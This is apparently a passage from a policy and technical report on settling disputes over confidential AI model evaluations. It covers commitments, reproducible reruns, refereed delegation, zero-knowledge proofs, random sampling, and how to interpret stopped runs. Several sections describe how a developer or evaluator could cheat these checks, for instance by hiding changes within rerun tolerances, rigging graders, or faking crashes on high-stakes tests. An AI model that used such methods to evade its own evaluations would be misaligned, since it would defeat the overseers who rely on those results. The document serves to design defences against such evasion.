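Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information. Suppose only the evaluator received the score, and the developer could demand a rerun to check any figure. The developer could try 60, then 61, and so on, and would find a score between 60 and 100 within 40 reruns. The enclave should therefore accept only claims that a party signed before the dispute. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* notes that a deliberate fault can also leak one bit each time, and recommends that the two sides agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before suspecting each other.

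### Four accusations

The original enclave should have rejected any upload that didn't match its commitment. So a party who claims the other side loaded the wrong model or swapped the questions is also claiming that the enclave was faulty or fake. The adjudicator needs to know which upload was wrong, and a failed rerun doesn't show that.

Each party can keep the random numbers it used to encrypt its original upload. The fresh enclave then encrypts the committed file again with the same numbers and checks whether the result matches the upload the party signed.

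| Accusation | What the parties committed to | What the adjudicator sees | What it learns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer loaded the wrong model | Weights, code and settings | The developer's signature on its upload, and the enclave's one-word answer | Whether the upload was the committed model | If not, the score is void and the developer is responsible |
| The evaluator swapped the questions | Questions and random seed | The evaluator's signature on its upload, and the one-word answer | Whether the upload held the committed questions | If not, the score is void and the evaluator is responsible |
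| The grader was rigged | Grading program or rubric | The one-word answer, or a second panel's count | Whether the agreed grading gives the recorded grades | If not, the grades are void |
| The reported score is false | Answers and score | The signed report, and the one-word answer | Whether the committed inputs give that score | If not, the score is void, but the cause may stay open |

A match in the first row is reliable only if the commitment is well designed. Gloria Z warns that a bad hashing scheme can give two very different models the same hash, even if nobody breaks the hash function. For example, a scheme that records the weights but not their arrangement would give a 2×3 table the same hash as a 3×2 table with the same weights in the same order. The commitment also has to cover settings such as feature flags, which can change what the model does without changing its weights.

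A rigged grader is harder to expose. Suppose the evaluator's program counts refusals as harmful, and the developer approved a redacted version that hid the line that does this. Every rerun will match the original result, because the program hasn't changed. The adjudicator could instead have an enclave run the committed program on a few hundred invented answers whose correct grades both sides accept, and release the number of grading mistakes.

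When humans do the grading, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot, a second panel needs to check disputed grades. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI representatives also belonged to the MLCommons working groups that produced the criteria for a violation. That makes AVERI well qualified, but a developer who disputed its grades would want somebody else to check them. Suppose trials show that two honest panels usually count within 12 of each other on 400 answers. If the first panel counted 92 harmful answers and the second counts 60, the first probably departed from the rubric. A second count of 84 would be within the usual difference, so it would not resolve the dispute. The second panel also has to read the questions and answers, so this check exposes the evaluator's secrets to a few more people.

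If a party misreports the enclave's signed score, the signatures prove it. The fourth accusation is harder to decide when the claim is that the enclave's score is itself wrong.

### Getting the same answers twice

A rerun is useful only if honest runs always give the same answers, and AI chips don't guarantee that. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and two kinds of chip may add the parts in different orders. A tiny difference can change which word a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

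*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that fixes the order of arithmetic operations wherever it affects the result and lets the rest run in parallel. With RepOps, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer to answer on an A100 processor. A version with 1 billion took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a smaller chip. RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and one processor per run, while the largest models need many processors and often use numbers with fewer bits.

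Cankaya would rather record the order than change it. The record would cover the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they handled together at each step. Only the last of these changes during a run. With this record, other hardware can imitate the original arithmetic, including its rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, but says his software is not yet efficient.

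*TAO* (2025) accepts small differences instead. It measures how much error each kind of operation normally produces and treats only larger differences as grounds for a dispute. This avoids the slower arithmetic, but a cheat could hide changes smaller than the tolerance. Some disputes also end in a committee vote, because the theoretical limit on the error is too loose to decide them.

### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

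Suppose each side has the test repeated in an enclave it chose, and one rerun gives 16% while the other gives 23%. The adjudicator may not be able to run the model itself. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed a method for this situation, called refereed delegation, in which the referee recomputes only one step. If two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a step where they agree beforehand and disagree afterwards. For a run of a million steps, the adjudicator finds it like this:

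1. Each side sends the hash of its machine's state after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes differ, the search continues in the first half. If they match, it continues in the second half.
3. The sides repeat this at the midpoint of the remaining stretch.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so twenty rounds reduce 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps to one. The adjudicator performs that step from the state both sides accept and checks which side's next state is right.

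Arun and colleagues adapted this method to AI models. Their referee finds the training or inference step where the two sides' results first differ, then the operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. At each stage the sides send a list of fewer than 100 hashes at once, which is faster than repeatedly halving the range to search. If each side keeps 20 checkpoints at every level, it has to repeat less than 6% of its work during the dispute.

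The two records of the disputed operation can differ in three ways:

- If the records describe different operations, the referee checks the model's design.
- If they list different inputs, the referee asks for a Merkle proof, or looks up the earlier operation that produced the input.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee performs the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

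Arun and colleagues' referee may see the model and the data, but an adjudicator in an enclave dispute may not. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the two sides search through the model's layers, and then through the multiplications within one layer, to find where they disagree. They have to reveal only the disputed state, which is often some of the model's intermediate values. Chan and colleagues work for a company in this field, and their performance figures come from simulations.

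Intermediate values could still reveal part of a question or a slice of the weights. The parties can reduce this leakage by continuing the search down to a single multiplication, so that the adjudicator sees only a few numbers. The search would take 49 rounds for the test of 560 trillion multiplications considered earlier. The adjudicator could also hand the last step to a third enclave.

Arun and colleagues guarantee that if one side is honest, the referee accepts its result. If both sides lie, the referee rejects one false result and accepts the other. Two rivals are unlikely to submit the same false result deliberately, but their enclaves could both produce it through a shared fault if they ran in the same data centre.

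### Proving a result without opening the record

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a dispute, the statement might be "the committed model, run on the committed questions, gives 92 harmful answers". The adjudicator could check the proof without trusting any chip.

Making the proof requires both secrets, however, and neither party has both, so an enclave would have to make it. The parties would still rely on the chip for secrecy, but a developer with a stolen attestation key couldn't forge a proof of a false score.

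Proofs for large models used to be impractically slow but are getting much faster. Cankaya reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Sable* (2026) converts this to 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. Its own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it runs on a better processor, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. *Sable* puts FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge and so keeps the data secret, at 0.56 trillionths for each parameter the model actually uses.

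Suppose the 400 questions and answers contain 75,000 tokens, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. If proving time grew in proportion, one processor would need about 2.6 days at zkLLM's rate and 70 minutes at FlashProve's. Long answers would take longer, because FlashProve's figure comes from passages of 1,024 tokens. Ordinary processors are far slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2 Large over just 16 tokens took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

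Proofs can also cover training, which would matter if the accusation were about how the developer made its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM with a faster method. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The faster method commits to all the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few of them. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer would have to limit how often anyone could request a proof.

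Proofs have two other limits in a dispute. According to Cankaya, the standard systems hide the model's weights but require its architecture to be public, and a developer with proprietary code may refuse to disclose it. They also work with whole numbers, so a proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. This discrepancy could change the verdict when a score is close to the limit, such as 73 harmful answers against a limit of 72.

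### Storing the evidence and opening a sample

Cankaya's 2026 proposal is for rival states that don't trust each other's chips at all. It is a working draft in which he invites experts to correct him. In place of attestation, it relies on stored evidence, random checks and guards:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic entering and leaving the AI machines.
2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The inspected state gets the same hashes and stores the traffic itself.
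3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random.
4. The inspected state loads the matching traffic into an isolated room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separate sets of machines repeat the work. One is trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party.
6. The result comes out only if all the machines agree.

The room can include fast chips that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but not the claimed output, so a dishonest chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chip's result with the claimed output.

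Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the stored traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the inspected state fails outright. If the repeated work gives a different result, or the machines disagree with each other, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a fault.

Random checks work well because a cheat has to escape all of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, n checks find at least one with probability

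1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so 300 checks detect a 1% rate of false records 95% of the time, however large the data centre is. The same idea could limit how many questions a dispute exposes. To turn 92 harmful answers into 72, a cheat would have to falsify 20 of the 400. Checking 60 answers at random would find at least one of them about 96% of the time.

### Who could be neutral

In the Gemini pilot, Google was the developer, cloud host and attestation verifier, so it couldn't have judged a dispute with AVERI. OpenMined isn't fully independent either, because it lists Google among the early funders of PySyft and Trask holds posts at both organisations. These ties don't suggest misconduct, and a pilot needs close cooperation, but they would disqualify Google and OpenMined as adjudicators.

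Under World Trade Organization rules, citizens of the governments in a dispute can't serve on the panel that hears it unless the parties agree. An equivalent rule for evaluations would exclude anyone employed or funded by either party, and would require reruns on a cloud that neither party owns. Finding an independent auditor may be easier than persuading a developer to upload its best model to a competitor's cloud.

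Refereed delegation makes the adjudicator's neutrality less important, because the adjudicator's last step is small enough for other people to repeat, which would make bias easy to expose. Cankaya's three sets of machines have a similar effect, since each side relies on its own set. Neutrality matters most in disputes about human grading, where nobody can recompute the answer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. Under its "managed access" rules, the inspected state can protect secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, and limiting sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. No state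 requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure has not had a real test.

Trade panels let more people see the secrets. In the dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, approved people could read the most sensitive business data on isolated computers in secured rooms. This works better for prices and contracts, which lose their value over time, than for model weights, which a thief could copy and use at once.

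Nuclear inspections have come closest to giving only a one-word answer. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analysed radiation readings from warheads and told inspectors only "go" or "no-go". The two sides developed the software together and ran it on simple hardware they could inspect. A frontier model needs far more complex machines, and Cankaya notes that there is no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no hidden weaknesses.

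### Missing evidence and undecidable cases

Every method above works only if someone has kept the secrets. Cankaya's rule treats missing evidence as an outright failure, which removes the incentive to destroy it. Without that rule, a developer who had loaded the wrong model could delete the file and leave the adjudicator nothing to check.

The parties should decide beforehand who must store each item and for how long. The developer would keep the weights, the evaluator would keep the questions, and each would keep the random numbers that open its own commitments. Both would keep the encrypted answers. If the evaluator accuses the developer of misreporting the score but has deleted the questions, the adjudicator should dismiss the complaint. Otherwise, a party could make a false accusation and then delete the evidence that would disprove it.

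A strict storage rule would punish an honest party that lost its only copy to a disk failure. To reduce this risk, each party could give an encrypted copy to an outside archive and split the key among several institutions. A developer that won't let its weights leave its own buildings, even encrypted, would have to accept the risk. Losing a file breaks the storage rule but doesn't prove that the score was false.

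The adjudicator can't always decide who was at fault, even if all the evidence survives. If both uploads match their commitments but the answers don't match the rerun, somebody may have tampered with the original machine, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Treating every mismatch as an accident would let cheats escape, but calling them all violations would soon wreck an agreement. He wants tests beforehand to measure how often innocent faults occur, followed by an agreed series of steps in which each side discloses more. He leaves the details of those steps open.

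The adjudicator also cannot settle close calls by human graders, or claims that a grading rule is unfair if the parties never agreed what fair grading would be. If both parties have lost their records, nobody can check the score, and the adjudicator should label it unverified rather than true or false.

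## Whether withdrawal, refusal or a crash is evidence of noncompliance

When an enclave stops partway through a test and nobody can show why, the stop is the only evidence left. Customers, regulators and treaty partners then have to decide whether a developer with an acceptable model would have let this happen. Economists have studied a similar question about sellers who don't disclose the quality of their goods.

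### Why silence can reveal a bad result

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out what economists now call the unravelling argument. Suppose each developer holds a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and can either publish proof of it or say nothing. Readers guess the grades of those who say nothing.

1. If readers guess the average, 3, every developer with a 4 or a 5 does better by publishing.
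2. The silent developers now have grades of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 publish.
3. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 publish.
4. Only developers with a 1 are still silent, and readers can tell exactly what they are hiding.

The argument needs six premises, and an enclave evaluation satisfies some of them better than others.

| Premise | In an enclave evaluation |
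|---|---|
| Readers know that the developer has a result | Doubtful after a crash, because a log may show only that a run began |
| The developer knows its result | Only roughly, from private tests, if the score is sealed |
| Nobody can publish a false result | True while attestation is reliable |
| Publishing costs nothing | Often false, because a score can expose a secret capability |
| Everyone wants a high grade | True of a company that needs approval, but a state may want to keep rivals guessing |
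| Readers draw the full inference | Partly true, according to experiments |

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the chain can stop early if readers aren't sure that a silent party has anything to disclose. Suppose 20% of runs crash whatever the grade. If developers with a 1 or 2 stay silent, the silent group also includes developers with grades of 3 to 5 whose runs crashed, and its average is about 2.08. A developer with a 2 is then slightly better off staying silent. At a crash rate of 5%, the same group would average only 1.67, so developers with a 2 would publish. What readers can infer from silence therefore depends on how often honest runs fail.

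Drawbacks to publishing have a similar effect. If they are equivalent to losing 0.6 of a grade, a developer with a 2 gets 1.4 by publishing and 1.5 by staying silent along with the developers that got a 1.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last premise in a laboratory experiment. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it truthfully or stay silent. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first player usually reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. After silence, guesses were too high on average. Players who withheld numbers had predicted this fairly accurately, and a player with a 2 earns more by hiding it whenever the average guess after silence is above 2. Guessers became more suspicious after repeated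 feedback on their mistakes.

Film studios have taken advantage of the same credulity. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that films withheld from critics until release tended to be worse than average, but that withholding them was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the American box office. Treaty inspectors have more at stake than cinema-goers and more time to think, so they would probably be less credulous. They may also make the opposite mistake and treat every fault as a sign of guilt.

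### What one stop proves

Suppose 5% of honest runs crash, noncompliant parties stop 60% of their runs, and one party in ten is noncompliant. Among 1,000 parties with one run each, 60 of the 100 noncompliant ones stop and 45 of the 900 honest ones crash. The probability that a party whose run stopped is noncompliant is

60 / (60 + 45) ≈ 57%

If the same party's next run also stops, for an independent reason, the probability rises to

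(0.1 × 0.6²) / (0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.05²) ≈ 94%

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | After one stop | After two stops in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 57% | 94% |
| One party in 100 is noncompliant | 11% | 59% |
| 17% of honest runs crash | 28% | 58% |
| After one innocent crash, the next run has a 50% chance of crashing too | 57% | 62% |

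The last row describes a faulty cable that nobody has replaced. Two stops with a shared cause provide little more evidence than one, so an adjudicator should find out whether the second run used the same machine.

Completed runs are also evidence. Each stop multiplies the odds of noncompliance by 12, and each completed run divides them by about 2.4. If a party starts with a 10% probability of being noncompliant, one stop followed by three completed runs brings it to 9%, before anyone looks at the scores.

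This matters because honest parties will have stops too. A developer that carries out 40 honest runs a year has an 87% chance of at least one crash:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A rule that treated any stop as a violation would therefore find most honest developers noncompliant within a year. The 94% figure applies to a party whose only two runs both stopped, not to one with two stops in 40 runs, which is the average for a 5% crash rate.

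### How often large jobs really fail

Published failure rates come mainly from training runs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). That is one interruption every three hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

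An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, trained on 992 processors and had a worse record. Its developers counted at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures and estimated more than 70 automatic ones, or roughly one restart per 14,000 GPU-hours. If failures grow in proportion to GPU-hours, an evaluation would have these chances of at least one interruption:

| Size of the run | At Llama 3's rate | At OPT-175B's rate |
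|---|---|---|
| 1 processor for 10 hours | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 256 processors for 10 hours | 5% | 17% |
| 256 processors for a week | 57% | 96% |

The assumed 5% is therefore realistic for a big ten-hour test on reliable machines, but far too high for a small one like the Gemini pilot, unless software causes most of the failures. Running a finished model also loads the machines differently than training does, and new enclave software may add failures. These rates are a starting point for negotiation, and the parties should measure their own.

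An interruption also doesn't have to end a test. Each question is usually independent of the others, so 32 servers with eight processors each could divide the questions, and if one server failed, the rest could take over its share. Honest stops would then be rarer, which would make any stop stronger evidence of noncompliance. If the crash rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, one stop would raise the probability of noncompliance to 93% instead of 57%.

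A dishonest host benefits from a high expected crash rate, because its deliberate stops then look normal. It could insist on unreliable machines, or fake crashes while the parties are measuring the rate. The parties should therefore measure the rate in supervised runs with public models and questions, and agree on it before any real test.

### A cheat who imitates bad luck

A noncompliant developer has no reason to stop 60% of its runs once it knows how inspectors calculate the probability of noncompliance. If it deliberately stops only one run in 20, in addition to ordinary crashes, just under 10% of its runs end early, compared with 5% for an honest party. One run that ends early then raises the probability of noncompliance only to 18%, and two out of two raise it to 30%.

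A cheating developer that imitates an honest one can suppress only about two results in 40 runs, and inspectors see nearly all the others. That may be enough if its model fails only two important tests, but not if it fails most of them. Suppose 38 of the 40 runs are routine and two test whether the model will help with biological weapons. The developer stops both of those runs and ends the year with about four stops in total. An honest developer would have four or more in about 14% of years, so the total looks unremarkable.

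Which tests stop is more revealing. An honest developer would have crashes on both biological tests only about once in 400 years. Inspectors should therefore compare the stop rate on high-stakes tests with the rate on routine ones. They need to name the high-stakes tests in advance, because anyone who searches 40 runs for a suspicious pattern afterwards will probably find one.

### How sport and the courts treat missing evidence

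The World Anti-Doping Code makes it an offence to refuse a test without compelling justification, so sports officials don't have to infer that the athlete was doping. The standard ban is four years, the same as for deliberately taking a steroid. A lighter penalty for refusal would give every athlete who expected to fail a reason to refuse.

The case of the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang tested the exception for justified refusals. In 2018 he challenged the credentials of the testers who came to collect his samples, and a guard smashed the container holding his blood. The Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years. A Swiss court set that ruling aside because of an arbitrator's apparent bias, and a second panel banned him for four years and three months. The first panel noted that he could have left the sealed sample with the testers and disputed their credentials later. An enclave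 makes a similar rule possible. A developer with a complaint could let the run finish, leave the score encrypted and ask the adjudicator to decide whether anyone may open it.

American federal courts are more cautious about lost evidence. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it. If other sources can't replace the information and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. The committee that drafted the 2015 version reasoned that carelessness doesn't imply the lost files were unfavourable, because careless people lose helpful evidence too.

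The two rules fit different situations. An athlete can almost always give a sample, so refusal is normally a choice, whereas a company can lose files unintentionally. Withdrawing from an evaluation or refusing to approve a run resembles the athlete's refusal, while an unexplained crash resembles the lost files. Intent is harder to establish for a crash than for lost files, because a court can question witnesses under oath and an evaluator usually can't.

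### How states have treated refusals

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't show who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania's control of the waters didn't by itself prove that it knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But because a state's exclusive control can prevent a victim from getting direct evidence, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The court held Albania responsible because it had kept a close watch on the channel and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying.

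Host control of an enclave raises the same problem. The judgment supports letting inspectors who can't enter the machine room rely on indirect evidence, but one stop at 57% falls far short of the court's standard.

In the same case, Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to hand over naval orders that the court had requested. The judges noted the refusal but drew no conclusion from it beyond what the ships' conduct showed.

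North Korea's refusal in 1993 led to a firmer response, partly because inspectors already had other evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency had found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its declarations, and asked for special inspections of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but announced it again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

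North Korea's refusal was a breach whatever the two sites contained, so the board didn't have to prove that the country had a bomb. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to apply this to AI agreements. A treaty could presume that an uncooperative state has broken the main rule, or it could treat the lack of cooperation as a procedural violation. The procedural version is easier to defend because it doesn't require a claim about what an untested model can do. But the inspectors still don't get the result, and the North Korean case shows that a state can leave the treaty.

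The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections also protect against malicious accusers. A state can't refuse an inspection, but the treaty's Executive Council can stop it within 12 hours, by a three-quarters vote, if the request is frivolous or abusive. After an inspection, the Council can consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay for it. In an AI evaluation, a comparable rule would make an evaluator pay for tests it demanded without good reason.

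### The case for assuming the worst

Advocates of a strict rule can argue that any leniency encourages developers to stop evaluations. If an unexplained stop is presumed to be a failure, a developer gains nothing by stopping, and no one has to lock up a deposit.

The rule also puts the burden on the host, which is best able to prevent and explain crashes. A host can buy backup power, keep records and divide the work among several machines, while an outsider can do none of these. Once hosts know that readers will count a crash against them, honest ones have a strong reason to prevent crashes. Honest hosts then stop less often, so readers who treat a stop as noncompliance are more often right.

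These arguments are strongest for deliberate refusals and for tests that a developer must pass before releasing a model. In those cases, a missing result can be treated as "no pass" without accusing anyone.

### Honest reasons to stop

A developer may have to stop a run to protect the secrets in the enclave. Suppose that on the third day of a week-long test, researchers announce an attack that extracts the attestation keys of the chip in use. A careful developer would switch the machine off at once, whatever score it expected. A rule that treated every stopped run as noncompliance would punish this caution and encourage developers to leave their weights exposed.

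Fear of espionage can also be justified. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. An evaluator could likewise write questions that measure a developer's secret methods while claiming to test for safety. The developer might notice only when it saw the mock test. If it then refused to continue, its refusal would be stronger evidence of a problem with the questions than with its model.

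Iraq also shows how a wrong inference from obstruction can have terrible consequences. Its government obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, and many foreign officials concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them years earlier. They reported that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. A state with an unimpressive military model could refuse a test for the same reason, to hide its weakness. The unravelling argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every party would want to reveal the same kind of result.

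Under a strict rule that counts any stop as a fail, a dishonest evaluator could also fail the other party by writing grading code that crashes. The presumption of noncompliance should therefore never apply to a party whom the evidence clears.

These objections are strongest against an automatic finding of guilt. They are much weaker against requiring an explanation, because a developer that switched off a machine after an attack was published can cite the publication.

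### Rules between guilt and indifference

A fixed allowance permits a set number of unexplained stops. Anti-doping officials use one for athletes who miss tests without refusing them. Leading athletes must say where they will be for an hour each day, and they commit an offence if they have three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months.

Copying the number three would be a mistake for a developer with 40 runs a year, since an honest one with a 5% crash rate would have three or more stops about one year in three. The allowance has to grow with the number of runs:

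| Stops allowed in 40 runs | Honest developers who exceed the limit in a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.4% |

If the allowance is generous, a dishonest developer can use all of it on one test. The model with a true rate of 20% harmful answers passes 58% of the time if its developer can discard four failing runs of the same test, but would pass only 29% of the time with one discard. The parties should therefore set a limit for the year and a lower one for each test.

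A supervised rerun deals more directly with discarded runs. After an unexplained stop, the parties repeat the test within a few days on a neutral host, with staff from both sides present. They use the committed model, the same sealed questions and the same random seed, so the developer can't get an easier draw. If the run finishes, the parties use its score and don't need to argue about why the first run stopped.

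Refusing the rerun is further evidence of noncompliance. Suppose 10% of honest developers would refuse over secrecy concerns, and 60% of noncompliant ones would refuse to avoid failing. A refusal after one stop would then raise the probability of noncompliance from 57% to 89%. The 10% is a guess, and fewer honest developers should refuse if they help choose a neutral host. Supervised reruns suit important tests better than routine ones, because they take time and money and a state might reject foreign staff in its data centre.

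With a rising burden of explanation, each further stop requires more from the host. For a developer with 40 runs a year, the steps might be:

| Unexplained stops in 12 months | What the host owes |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A signed notice within a day, and machine records sealed for the adjudicator |
| 3 to 5 | Access to those records for the adjudicator, and a supervised rerun |
| 6 or more | Proof of an outside cause, or a finding that it broke the procedure |

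Any stop on a test the parties have marked as high-stakes would go straight to the second row. A stop that the adjudicator traces to the evaluator would count against the evaluator instead. The scheme follows the reasoning of Rule 37(e) for the first few stops, when an accident is plausible, and moves towards the anti-doping rule as accidents become less plausible. It still can't expose a cheat who stops one run a year and accepts the rerun when its model has a fair chance of passing.

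### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States, which have the most advanced AI models, have no such rules between them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. Two days after that report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

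Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes a duty to verify anything. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and compares them to voluntary Cold War confidence-building measures such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the US-China AI talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

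Presidents Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen that month. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

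If a country has never agreed to have a model tested, its refusal breaks no promise and reveals very little about whether it is compliant. If 95% of compliant states and 99% of noncompliant ones would refuse such a test, a refusal would raise the probability of noncompliance from an initial 10% to only 10.4%. Refusal becomes informative only after a state has promised to take part.

The two sides could still use the incident channel to report stopped runs if they ever began joint tests. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for alerting the other side. Sharing test methods could also help them agree on a normal crash rate, which every calculation about stopped runs depends on.
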